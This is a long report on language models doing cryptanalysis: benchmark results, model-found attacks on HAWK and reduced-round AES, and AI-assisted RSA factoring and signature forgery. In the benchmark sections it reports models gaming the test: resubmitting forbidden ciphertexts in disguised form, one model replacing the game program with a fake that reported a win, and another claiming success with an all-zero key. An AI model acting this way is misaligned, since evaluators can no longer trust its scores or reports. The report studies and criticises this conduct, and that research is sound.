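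The researchers then gave three models the published attacks on the 49 first-tier schemes. Opus 4.8 went from breaking 36 schemes to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40 and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. The papers mainly helped by pointing a model to an easier target, such as forging one message instead of recovering the key. For nearly half of the schemes they broke with the papers available, the models never opened the paper. In one case the paper hurt performance, because Sonnet 5 tried the much longer published attack on a signature scheme called pqsigRM and didn't finish, though it had forged signatures within seconds without the paper.

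### Why the models failed

The published attacks had little effect, which suggests that the stronger models seldom failed for lack of knowledge. In most failed runs, the model identified the right weakness and often named a suitable attack, but ran out of time before it had a working program. In some, the model chose a harder goal than necessary. Opus 4.8 failed on three schemes because it tried to do more than forge a message, while the other models only forged one.

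Many other runs stalled because the model passed the problem to a general-purpose solver and waited. On 18 rounds of Simon, Opus 4.8 repeatedly concluded that it should use a differential attack or another specialised method, but went back to the solver each time. Sonnet 5 often had a sound analysis but did not finish a program before the run ended. Haiku 4.5 did worst, and in most of its runs it reported success without an attack, sometimes after submitting an all-zero key.

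No model broke SIKE, WalnutDSA or Compact-LWE in two hours. All three have published attacks, but these are laborious to program. Breaking SIKE, for example, requires advanced mathematics of elliptic curves that researchers applied to it only in 2022 and 2023. A separate comparison within the Claude family lists only SIKE and WalnutDSA as unbroken, so one of the older Claude models may have broken Compact-LWE.

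Given 16 hours, Mythos 5 broke WalnutDSA after 3.5 hours and SIKE after 8.9, and raised its first-tier total to 47 of 49. In the second tier, it solved 57 tasks it had previously failed and failed 12 it had previously solved, which the researchers attributed to chance. On about 49 of the 57, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run but needed more time to find a faster method or to write and debug the program. For MQDSS, a post-quantum signature scheme, it found an attack on a reduced version in the shorter run that would have taken 45 processor-hours, and in the 16-hour run it found one that was nearly instant.

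The extra time helped much less against full-strength designs. Mythos 5 broke nine more of them, mostly because of errors in the code. A two-hour test therefore greatly underestimates how many weakened schemes a model can break, but its estimate for sound designs is more accurate.

When a scheme seemed secure, most models spent the remaining time looking for a way around the test. For example, they submitted the forbidden ciphertext with different capitalisation or spacing, hoping the challenger would decrypt it without recognising it. GPT-5.5 was the most persistent and ran hundreds of automated sessions for a single idea. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that runs the game and replaced it with a fake that reported a win, and the benchmark accepted the result. Opus 4.8, by contrast, built its own copy of the scheme, tried a real attack on it and then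 reported that it had failed.

Such behaviour varies a lot between models. R&D World reports OpenAI's results from ExploitGym, a test of software attacks in which some targets were decoys. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the decoys in 56% of runs, while the later GPT-6 Astra avoided them. ExploitGym is a different kind of task, so these results don't show whether Astra would also avoid attacking the software that runs a cryptography test. But they suggest that somebody has to read the transcripts before accepting a surprising score.

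### Models that could not take the test

Fluri and colleagues also wanted to test GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, even though the benchmark's instructions explain at length that the research is academic, that every key is artificial and that no real system is at risk. Such an explanation arguably shouldn't be enough, since a criminal could paste in the same one.

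The researchers could test Mythos 5 only because they were working with Anthropic, which employs three of the paper's eight authors. Other academics would have had to leave out the model with the best score. Anthropic's Fable models are restricted versions of Mythos, so Mythos 5 may also be the best available indication of what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. Such restrictions don't apply to models that anyone can download and run, such as GLM-5.2, which broke 32 of the 49 schemes in the first tier.

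Safeguards can also distort a score without stopping the test. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a prompt, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent it to the older Opus 4.8. The switch appeared only in a separate log, so an evaluator who overlooked the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Evaluators who used Anthropic's API got a refusal instead, and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

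Safeguards can change a model's benchmark score. In September 2026, the testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, a set of 262 tasks, and older Claude models had to take over on 195 of them. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 22.90% with the older models' answers included and 10.69% if those tasks count as failures. Neither figure measures what Fable 5.1 could do without safeguards. On a cryptanalysis test, a low score for a guarded model could likewise mean that it lacks the skill or that it wasn't allowed to try.

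### Newer models and attacks outside the benchmark

Developers could fill the gap, since they can test their models before adding safeguards. Anthropic said in July that it would keep using CryptanalysisBench to track its models' progress. However, the summary of its system card, the safety report released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists four security tests that all concern software vulnerabilities: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 beat Claude Opus 5 on all four, which is consistent with a general rise in ability, but these tests don't measure cryptanalysis.

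Researchers have also used language models to look for flaws in schemes outside the benchmark. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, August 2026) describes agents that propose a weakness, test it and produce a reproducible example, which a human then reviews to decide whether it amounts to a break. The agents found eight published constructions that don't meet their claims or fail at their stated parameters. One was a commitment scheme, which should prevent a sender from changing a message after committing to it, but the agents found that a commitment could be opened to reveal any message. Another was a voting protocol that was supposed to prevent vote buying by stopping voters from proving how they had voted, but voters could still prove it.

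Naskrecki notes that each failure was in what the designers had built on top of a hard mathematical problem. The problem remained hard, but the design let an attacker avoid solving it. The two design flaws from July were similar, since neither model had to break SpoC's scrambling function or solve the lattice problem behind KINDI. A well-studied foundation may protect a new scheme less than its designers expect.

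In November 2026, the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported that an unreleased model had gone further on the second tier, with the same setup as Fluri and colleagues. The model broke two post-quantum schemes, LOCKER and ROLLO-I, at full parameters by solving the mathematical problem on which their security depends. For LOCKER, it cut the data the solver had to hold from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, and the attack then took two seconds. An attack on one version of ROLLO-I recovered a working secret key in about six seconds on a single processor core.

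The model also found collisions in two full-strength hash functions, Waterfall and Blender, in at most a few seconds. Blender and LOCKER had been among the ten schemes broken through coding errors in July. MiniMax's model found Blender's bugs too, but it also broke the underlying design, and it attacked LOCKER only after repairing bugs in the reference code. Fluri and colleagues had found design flaws in two full-strength schemes using five models, and four months later a single model had broken the designs of four other schemes.

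The same model found more than a dozen unreported bugs in reference code. In DRS, a post-quantum signature scheme, a programmer had typed "&" instead of "&&" in the code that checks signatures, and the model used the mistake to forge signatures in less than a second. MiniMax also reports forgeries and key recoveries against several recently published schemes outside the benchmark. LOCKER, ROLLO-I, Waterfall, Blender and DRS had all dropped out of their competitions years earlier, so the breaks don't expose anyone who uses the schemes NIST selected.

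## Attacks on HAWK and reduced-round AES found by a language model

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks found by its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. Unlike with most benchmark tasks, nobody knew beforehand whether a solution existed. One attack, on a signature scheme called HAWK that NIST was considering as a standard, reduces the work of recovering a key of the smallest size from about 2^64 operations to 2^38. The other makes an attack on seven-round AES-128 between 200 and 800 times faster. Finding each attack cost about $100,000 in computing at Anthropic's prices. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme the day after publication. The AES result does not affect anyone who uses AES.

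### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

In May 2026, NIST advanced nine schemes to the third round of its search for additional post-quantum signatures. HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among them, according to The Hacker News (2026). *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) explains that HAWK was attractive because it signs quickly, uses only whole-number arithmetic and produces signatures of just 555 bytes. Its weakness was that it was new. A participant in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST as wanting a better understanding of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions".

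HAWK hides a simple lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. The secret key B describes this grid through an unusual set of basis vectors. The public key Q = B\*B, where B\* is the conjugate transpose of B, gives the lengths of those vectors and the angles between them but not their directions. An attacker therefore sees the grid as if it had been rotated by an unknown amount, and has to undo the rotation. Cryptographers call this the lattice isomorphism problem. The attacker can succeed by finding any matrix that gives the same Q, because it can sign messages just as well as B.

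HAWK keeps keys small by building B from four polynomials with n coefficients each, where n is 256, 512 or 1,024. The polynomials multiply under the rule x^n = −1, and this arithmetic has symmetries. For example, replacing x with −x flips the sign of the coefficient of every odd power of x, and the result is the same whether the replacement happens before or after polynomials are added or multiplied.

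In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed that anyone who knew an additional symmetry of HAWK's disguised lattice could recover the key by working in about half as many dimensions. They didn't show how to find such a symmetry, and they wrote that their result did not affect HAWK's security.

Mythos Preview found one by using the substitution of −x for x. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, write τ(B) for the secret key after this substitution and define the matrix

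V = B⁻¹ τ(B),

which records how the substitution changes the key. The attacker can't calculate V directly, because she doesn't know B. But V satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients she can get from the public key. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice with n dimensions instead of the original 2n, and V is one of its shortest vectors.

The new lattice is also a cubic grid with nearly half of its directions stretched by a factor of √2. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, had already published an algorithm that untangles cubic grids by searching for shortest vectors in only about half of their dimensions. Straznickas and Weis prove that it also works on the stretched grid, so the hardest step of the attack takes place in n/2 + 1 dimensions. The method of van Gent and Pulles then turns V into a working key.

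The cost of finding a shortest vector grows exponentially with the dimension, so the saving is large. The table gives the figures that Straznickas and Weis report before and after the new attack:

| Version | Dimension of the hardest step | Cost of one search | Whole attack, in logic gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 → 129 | 2^62 → 2^38 | not given |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^150 → 2^108 |
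| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^274 → 2^150 | 2^288 → 2^182 |

The 2^38 in Anthropic's announcement is the amount of computation needed for one search for a shortest vector. The announcement gives the earlier figure as 2^64, slightly higher than the paper's. At the larger sizes, the proven version of the attack may need millions of searches, but one was enough in practice for HAWK-256.

Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The attack roughly halves the dimension, but it lowers the proven attack complexity for HAWK-512 only from 150 bits to 108. Under the less rigorous estimates that HAWK's designers had used for their own scheme, the complexity would fall to about 81 bits, much closer to half. All these figures exclude memory access, and the attack remains impractical against the two larger versions. The designers included the smallest version, HAWK-256, as a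 challenge for cryptanalysts and never meant it for use.

### How close other researchers were

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew the scheme on July 29, and NIST has recorded the withdrawal in its list of candidates. They could have restored the intended security by doubling the key size, but HAWK would have lost the efficiency that made it worth considering. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas says the team had deliberately pushed for maximum efficiency and "went one step too far". He adds that the attack defeats HAWK's design but not the underlying mathematics. The attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, or to the other post-quantum signature candidates.

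Ducas and van Gent were both impressed by the model's contribution but think people had done most of the work. Van Gent believes his research with Pulles was one modest step short of an attack. Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a final step is often easier because researchers know what result they are aiming for. He also points out that a human reached similar results later the same week.

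He is probably referring to *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026), which Mureau and Pellet-Mary submitted two days after Anthropic's announcement. Their attack works differently from the model's and reduces the dimension by less. For HAWK-512, it searches in at most 385 dimensions, compared with 257 for the model's attack and 513 for Ducas's algorithm on the original lattice. The difference seems to come from the choice of symmetry. Earlier attacks had relied on complex conjugation, which replaces x with 1/x. When Straznickas and Weis used conjugation in their own construction, they got a lattice with 3n/2 dimensions, the same number as in Mureau and Pellet-Mary's attack.

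Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, also thinks the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. He writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that it extends well-known tools that were "lying around", and that AI is especially good at this kind of thorough work. Saarinen agrees that the HAWK team knew most of the ingredients.

That makes it more striking that HAWK's designers missed the attack. They included Ducas and Pulles, who had helped develop the two main tools, so the people who understood these tools best also had the strongest reason to combine them. The model found the attack about a year after van Gent and Pulles's paper. Still, it could learn what to look for from a published result. The HAWK attack is good evidence that a language model can supply a missing step that experts have overlooked, but much weaker evidence that a model could start a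 new line of attack, which Ducas considers the harder part.

### A faster attack on seven rounds of AES

In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini start from the version of Derbez, Fouque and Jean's 2013 attack that needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, 2^99 time and 2^90 memory. Using the same amount of data, they reduce the time to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how they count operations. Fluri and colleagues list the balanced version of the 2013 attack instead.

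Both are meet-in-the-middle attacks. The attacker considers 256 inputs that differ in a single byte and follows one byte of the result through the four middle rounds of the cipher. That byte takes a sequence of 256 values, and only a tiny fraction of all such sequences can occur. The attacker stores the possible ones in a huge table, then guesses some bytes of the key, uses them to strip the outer rounds from real ciphertexts, and rejects the guess if the resulting sequence isn't in the table.

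Each key byte that the attacker doesn't have to guess reduces the work by a factor of up to 256. In 2010, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir noticed that one of the bytes only changes the order of the 256 values, so they recorded only how often each value occurs, and the byte no longer mattered. The model did something similar for another byte, on the output side of the table. This byte changes the values themselves, but in a regular way, because AES's substitution table comes from an algebraic formula. The model constructed a fingerprint of the sequence that stays the same whatever the byte is, and called the technique a Möbius bridge.

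The idea reduces the number of guesses from 2^96 to 2^88, but calculating the fingerprint in the obvious way is so slow that the attack would take 2^99.7 operations, more than the 2013 attack. The model then found several shortcuts that cut the work per guess from about half a million table lookups to 1,690, close to the older attack's 1,280. Further optimisations brought it below 400.

Nasr and Carlini also programmed the main steps of both attacks and timed them on the same machine. From these measurements, they estimate that the new attack is about 360 times faster than the one from 2013. When they applied their own optimisations to the older attack, the advantage fell to about 115 times, so part of the improvement comes from better engineering.

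The gain is smaller still by another common measure, the largest of data, time and memory. Data is the largest, at 2^105 plaintexts, and the new attack doesn't reduce it. Nasr and Carlini therefore worked out a second version that balances the three at about 2^96 each. This is about a 6.5-fold improvement on the best balanced attack from 2013, which needed 2^99 time, but neither version of the new attack is practical.

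Green calls the result a modest improvement and finds it much less interesting than the HAWK attack, though he counts it as real progress in technique. Six specialists commented on a draft, including Derbez, Jean and all three researchers behind the 2010 attack. Their comments aren't public, and the acknowledgement doesn't mean they endorse the result, but few people would be more likely to notice a mistake.

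### What people contributed

The person who worked with the model on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Anthropic describes this person's input as mostly project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas and on which software libraries to use for checking calculations. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One of them rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and eventually made it work. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours.

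Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for reviewing the work after the discovery and for pointing out where parts of the attack had come from. They add that AI assistance makes it harder to give proper credit, because a model may use an idea from a paper without naming the paper.

On AES, the model at first refused to make a serious attempt. Its early runs ended with reports that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote the program that coordinated its work so that it would look for new ideas, and it made some progress on six rounds. After the researcher suggested seven rounds, it worked for three days with only three more substantive prompts. These asked for new attacks instead of simple ones, told it not to switch to a different cipher,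 and reminded it that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

These prompts contained no cryptography, but they set the target and the standard of success, and they kept the model from giving up. If the researcher had accepted the model's first answer, the experiment would have counted as a failure. The full effort used about a billion output tokens, the word fragments that language models generate.

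In the session that produced the Möbius bridge, the model was told to invent an entirely new family of attacks on six-round AES, comparable in importance to differential cryptanalysis, according to a record that Anthropic (2026) published with the paper. It instead produced a clever extension of existing attacks on seven rounds. The record summarises the programs the model ran and their output rather than reproducing them in full.

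Nasr and Carlini write that a language model discovered the improvements "completely autonomously". This fairly describes the technical ideas, but not the whole project. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* points out that the model worked inside a system that researchers had built, and that it didn't decide to study AES or to publish anything. The two researchers also spent nearly a month, and several hundred hours, learning enough about the subject to check the attack and write the paper. The $100,000 covers only the model's computing, not this labour.

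### Why one attack was easier to check

Straznickas and Weis released the program for their attack on HAWK, so anyone can run it and confirm that it works without following the mathematics. They took two HAWK-256 public keys from the designers' key generator and recovered a working secret key for each. Every attempt succeeded within a few hours on a single server with 96 processor cores. They then signed messages with the recovered keys, and the designers' software accepted the signatures.

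On one processor core, the demonstration program took 19 seconds for n = 64 and 8.6 minutes for n = 128. The main idea clearly works, and the running time at smaller sizes grows about as expected. But the program uses faster methods than those in the proof. Nobody has tried it on HAWK-512, so the claims about the larger sizes rest on the proof and on estimates of the computation required.

Nobody can run the AES attack, so Nasr and Carlini had to test it in parts:

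- They tried all 2^32 values of four key bytes for one random key, and only the correct value produced a matching fingerprint.
- They ran the complete attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight of the keys they tried. Trying every key would have been far quicker, but the purpose was to see whether the steps work together.
- They ran it on real seven-round AES-128 with two forms of help. They used the key to pick out suitable plaintexts, which an attacker could find only by collecting 2^105 of them, and they built only a very small part of the table. The attack recovered the key in all 50 trials.

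Together, these tests make a basic error unlikely. The exact speed-up is less certain, because the total work is still calculated from measured parts. The day after publication, Green questioned whether the improvement would survive if somebody worked out every detail. The timings address only part of that objection.

Nasr and Carlini also used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that two unrelated sequences almost never share a fingerprint. The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish that the attack works. The theorem applies to the full 256-bit fingerprint, whereas the attack stores only 13 bytes of it to save space. It also assumes that wrong guesses produce random sequences, which the researchers tested but could not prove.

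This is an example of a problem Green describes. Formal proofs can help with results that nobody can test directly, but a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and experts often have to judge whether that statement is the right one. Green considers verification the new bottleneck in cryptanalysis. He writes that models now produce real results but are much better at producing misleading results that look real. Anthropic's experience supports him, since the model needed one week for the AES attack and the researchers needed about four to become confident in it.

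People make mistakes of this kind too, and language models can help find them. A month before Anthropic's announcement, Cong Ling and three colleagues had proposed a different attack on HAWK. It would have been far more serious, with a running time that grew only polynomially with the key size, but it depended on four unproven assumptions that they considered very plausible. Saarinen spent two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts implementing the attack with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In 8 dimensions, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded, but in 16 dimensions none of 51 did. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption, and Ling later accepted that one of the assumptions was wrong.

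After the announcement, Ling wrote to a NIST forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". He has some reason to say so, since a model had helped to refute his attack and another had then found a better one. But Saarinen's account shows how much a specialist can still contribute. Saarinen broke the task into small steps, tested each one against simpler versions of HAWK and had models from different companies check each other's work. He expects conferences will eventually require machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution.

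### Shorter reports and missing failures

Anthropic also described five less developed results. The most impressive concerns LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts, which nobody could collect. The model found one that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, or about 17 gigabytes, and runs on a desktop computer in under an hour, though the same announcement elsewhere says a few hours. If the details hold up, this is a much larger improvement than the one on AES, because it turns a theoretical attack into a practical one. The full cipher still has 11 more rounds than the attack covers. Anthropic had not yet determined exactly how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover or how well it extends to 14 rounds.

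The model also found a practical key-recovery attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a runner-up to AES in the late-1990s competition. Earlier attacks on six rounds required more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts. For the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, the model improved known attacks by less than a factor of ten. Anthropic said in July that it hoped to publish the details soon, but it apparently hadn't done so by early December, and outsiders can't check any of these five results until it does. The LEA attack deserves the most confidence, because Anthropic says it can choose a random key and verify that the attack recovers that key.

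Green expects symmetric ciphers such as AES to resist attack better than public-key schemes, because their designers can make them as messy as they like. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical structure with a trapdoor, and an attacker may find another way to exploit that structure. The HAWK attack fits this explanation well. The AES attack partly fits it, since it exploits the unusually tidy algebra of the cipher's substitution table. The LEA attack fits less well, because LEA has no such table and mixes its data with additions, rotations and XORs. A full account of the LEA attack would therefore be more useful for judging Green's expectation than the AES paper is.

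Saarinen, working outside the large AI companies, has a comparable result that people can already check. His experiments with language models led to an improved attack on some versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. He used it to recover the secret keys for five puzzles from a contest that ended in 2024. One took about six minutes on a laptop. That puzzle had a difficulty rating of 252, and nobody had solved one rated above 83 before the deadline. The ratings are based on a very crude search, so they greatly overstate the difficulty. The attack works only for particular parameters, and Saarinen does not present it as evidence against Classic McEliece, the version that has become an international standard.

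Case reports like these show that a model can find a certain kind of attack, but they can't show how often it succeeds. Anthropic doesn't report how many schemes its researchers tried, how much they spent on the ones they failed to break, or how they chose HAWK. The $100,000 is the cost of one successful project. If one project in ten works and the others cost the same, each success costs about $1 million. CryptanalysisBench avoids this problem by reporting results for every target, but it usually gives a model only two hours for each.

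The published cases also can't show how well specialists would have done with similar resources. Nobody gave a team of lattice experts $100,000 to attack HAWK, and Mureau and Pellet-Mary's paper suggests that such a team might have found something. Lists of failed attempts would help with both questions, because they would show which targets models failed to break and let researchers check whether people later succeed on them. The only failures Anthropic describes in any detail are the early runs on AES, in which the model hardly tried.

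## RSA: factoring records and cheaper attacks on 1024-bit keys

The AI-assisted records and attacks on RSA in the autumn of 2026 relied mostly on known methods, whereas the HAWK attack depended on a mathematical step that experts had missed. RSA fails if anyone can factor the modulus N, the large number in the public key, into its two primes. In 1991, the company RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge, and researchers have since used them to test how large a number they can factor.

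Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, factored RSA-260 on September 3, 2026, and Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 on September 19. The blog post *New RSA number factored* explains that the names are confusing because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits. RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits, while RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 digits. The previous record, set in 2020, was RSA-250, which has 829 bits.

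### What Claude did

Early reports conflicted on whether AI helped factor RSA-260. Lu joked that he had used pencil and paper, according to Hall's *What's the tech behind the record-breaking RSA-260 crack?* (2026). He almost certainly used the number field sieve, the fastest known method for numbers of this size. Hall guessed that Lu had tried random primes until one divided the number, but no computer could have done that, because there are about 10^127 primes with 130 digits. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Hall that he would expect RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation.

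AI's part in the second record is clearer. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) writes that he factored the number with Claude and gives both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so around 1,100 GPUs were running at a time. The GPUs were otherwise idle, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

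The underlying method was the number field sieve, which dates from around 1990. Its basic idea works on 3233, the toy RSA modulus from Maskey and colleagues' test. The square of 57 is 3249, which is 16 more than 3233, and 16 is the square of 4. So

3233 = 57² − 4² = (57 − 4)(57 + 4) = 53 × 61.

The sieve finds suitable squares indirectly, because nobody can find them for a 270-digit number by direct search. It first collects a huge number of relations, which are equations involving only fairly small primes. It then solves an enormous system of linear equations to find a set of relations that multiply together to give squares. Collecting relations is most of the work and is easy to divide among many machines. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports a total of roughly 2,700 core-years for RSA-250, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Collecting relations took 2,450 core-years,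 and solving the linear equations took the other 250.

Programmers had also moved parts of the sieve to GPUs before. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* described how to do this for one computationally intensive step in collecting relations. Claude's contribution was therefore software engineering, although adapting a program this complicated usually takes specialists. Nobody has published a comparison with a team working without AI, so it is hard to say how much time Claude saved.

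### From 896 bits to 2,048

Websites and companies generally use RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more. The standard textbook formula for the sieve's running time gives an idea of how much harder those are to break:

L(N) = exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. For an 896-bit number, ln N is about 621 and the formula gives e^56.74. For a 2,048-bit number, ln N is about 1,420 and the result is e^81.02. Dividing one by the other gives

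e^(81.02 − 56.74) = e^24.28 ≈ 3.5 × 10^10.

A 2,048-bit key is therefore about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. At the efficiency of Weis's run, factoring one would take about 10^12 GPU-years, or 100,000 years on ten million GPUs. The table applies the same calculation to other key sizes.

| Number | Bits | Work relative to RSA-896 | GPU-years at the same efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
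| RSA-250 | 829 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 0.39 | 12 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 1 | 30 |
| 1024-bit key | 1,024 | 30 | 900 |
| 2048-bit key | 2,048 | 3.5 × 10^10 | 10^12 |

These figures are rough because the exponent given by Thomé (2022) in the lecture *CSE291-14* includes a term that disappears only as N grows towards infinity, and nobody knows its exact size for real keys. The formula also leaves out memory and the difficulty of solving the linear equations across many machines.

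Still, it agrees reasonably well with specialists' estimates. It makes RSA-260 about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-250, close to Thomé's factor of three. Starting from RSA-250's 2,700 core-years, it predicts about 540,000 core-years for a 1024-bit key, and the usual estimate is between 500,000 and a million. An error of even a thousandfold at 2,048 bits would leave a billion GPU-years of work. (Six AI-generated papers from Google Research, a likely source of November's rumours that AI had cracked RSA, proved how long the existing sieve takes but did not make it faster, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026).)

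The formula gives about 18,000 core-years for RSA-896 on the processors used as the reference for RSA-250. Weis needed 30 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of roughly 600 of those cores. The speedup comes from newer hardware and software written to exploit it, and the sieve's running time still grows just as steeply with the size of the key.

### Forging signatures without the private key

Between the second record and the end of September, news also emerged of an attack on RSA signatures that doesn't require factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes how Nadia Heninger of the University of California San Diego and her colleagues forged a signature for a 1024-bit key. The attack took about 1,380 core-years of computation over several months, hundreds of times less than factoring the key would take. The researchers wrote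 the program by hand and used no AI tools or GPUs, both of which they said would "almost certainly" make future attacks cheaper.

The attack exploits the way RSA signatures multiply. In the simplest form of RSA, the product of the signatures on 2 and 3 is a valid signature on 6. An attacker who can get signatures on enough well-chosen numbers can combine them into a signature that the key's owner never made. The researchers used a variant of the number field sieve to find the right combination, which is the hard part.

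The attack requires access to a system that will sign whatever it receives. Some systems do this on purpose, such as blind-signature schemes, in which the signer approves a message without seeing it. Most uses of RSA first compress the message to a short hash and then add padding, fixed data that fills out the block. These steps make it much harder to request signatures on numbers useful to the attack.

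TechSpot reports that the attack takes about 2^65 operations and that factoring a 1024-bit key takes 2^80, a ratio of about 33,000. The ratio is much smaller in the core-year estimates, between about 360 and 720. The smaller ratio is probably the better guide to how much computation an attacker would save, because the 1,380 core-years come from an actual run, while 2^80 is a conventional security level.

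The researchers estimate that forging a signature would take 2^90 operations for a 2048-bit key and 2^119 for a 4096-bit key. The 2048-bit attack would take 2^25 times as much work as the 1024-bit attack, or about 46 billion core-years. Blind-signature systems with 2048-bit keys therefore have less security than their designers intended, but the attack is still far from practical against them.

In a post collected under *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026), Schneier points out that the original research behind the attack is from 2007 and only the implementation is new. He adds that the attack doesn't recover the private key and works only on signatures without padding. Google DeepMind qualified the point about padding six weeks later.

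### DeepMind's agents and the same key

On November 6, Google DeepMind announced two sets of results on 1024-bit RSA. The first began with a rerun of the September forgery, using the same key and algorithm but a new program of about 33,500 lines written by two AI agents. The program needed 391 core-years instead of 1,380. This roughly 3.5-fold reduction came mainly from better code and better organisation of the computation, according to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, a Russian news report on the two papers. The agents ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed their bugs without manual debugging.

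The computation took 3.2 days, compared with five months for the September one. Most of this nearly 50-fold speed-up came from using more machines. DeepMind had up to 300,000 processor cores and 16 GPUs available. If the new program accounts for a factor of 3.5, the extra hardware accounts for the remaining factor of about 13.

The September team had attacked a hardware security module, a device that keeps a private key inside and signs on request. DeepMind also had an easier test, because it used a software imitation of such a device and a problem it knew in advance. A real attacker would need the device to sign about 4 billion chosen inputs before she could decide what to forge. At 1,000 signatures a second, that would take 46 days, so an operator who limits or monitors requests would have a good chance of stopping her.

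The mathematical result may matter more to people who run such devices. DeepMind's team found that padding stops helping once the attacker controls at least 65 of the block's 128 bytes. This can happen with PKCS#1 v1.5, a very common padding format, if the device lets the calling program supply that much of the data. In September, such padding had looked like a sufficient defence. Padding still protects a device that hashes the message itself, because the attacker then can't choose what goes into the block. For a 64-byte hash, the team tested only the mathematical conversion and did not forge a complete signature.

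Shorter hashes leave the attacker less to control. For a 32-byte hash, such as the widely used SHA-256, the team found a method that it estimates is about 1,600 times better than the best earlier one at 1,024 bits. Nobody has run it at a size that matters for security. The estimate only compares two forgery methods, so it doesn't mean that forging such a signature now takes little computation.

### Factoring keys in bulk

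DeepMind's second paper concerns an attacker who wants to factor many keys of the same length and can share some of the sieve's computation between them. Bernstein and Lange (2014) had already analysed this approach for special-purpose circuits in *Batch NFS*. They measured work as circuit size multiplied by running time, and found that sharing reduces the exponent in the work per key from 1.976 to 1.704.

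The new method would cut the computation needed for each additional 1024-bit key by a factor of about 30, after an initial shared computation that takes about as much work as factoring one key. News reports differ on what the 30 refers to. Antipov describes it as the saving on each further key, whereas WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), a Dutch report on the announcement, describes it as the saving over earlier methods for factoring keys in bulk, which would make the total saving larger.

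Even on the more cautious reading, the method would greatly reduce the computation needed to factor many keys. Suppose an attacker wants 100 keys that would each take one unit of computation to factor separately. The shared work takes one unit and the keys take 100/30, or about 3.3 units, so the total is about 4.3 units instead of 100. Each unit is at least 500,000 core-years by the usual estimate, so she would still need more than 2 million core-years. She would also have little reason to start unless she wanted several keys. Nobody has implemented the method, and the saving comes from a mathematical model.

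Bulk factoring only requires the attacker to collect public keys, whereas the forgery requires access to a signing device. NIST's guidance has long ruled out new signatures with 1024-bit keys, although it still allows systems to check old ones.

People contributed a great deal to this work. DeepMind researchers Dj Dvijotham and Abhradeep Thakurta led it, working with Heninger, who had co-written the September attack, and Thomé, who had helped set the RSA-250 record. WATTBA says that the agents found the weaknesses under human guidance. This guidance could have been anything from choosing the problem to suggesting the decisive step, so the results are weaker evidence of independent discovery than the HAWK attack, where the person involved was not an expert in the field. The division of labour is clearer in the rerun, where people had already invented the algorithm and shown that it worked,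 and the agents wrote a faster program for it.

### Faster code and better algorithms

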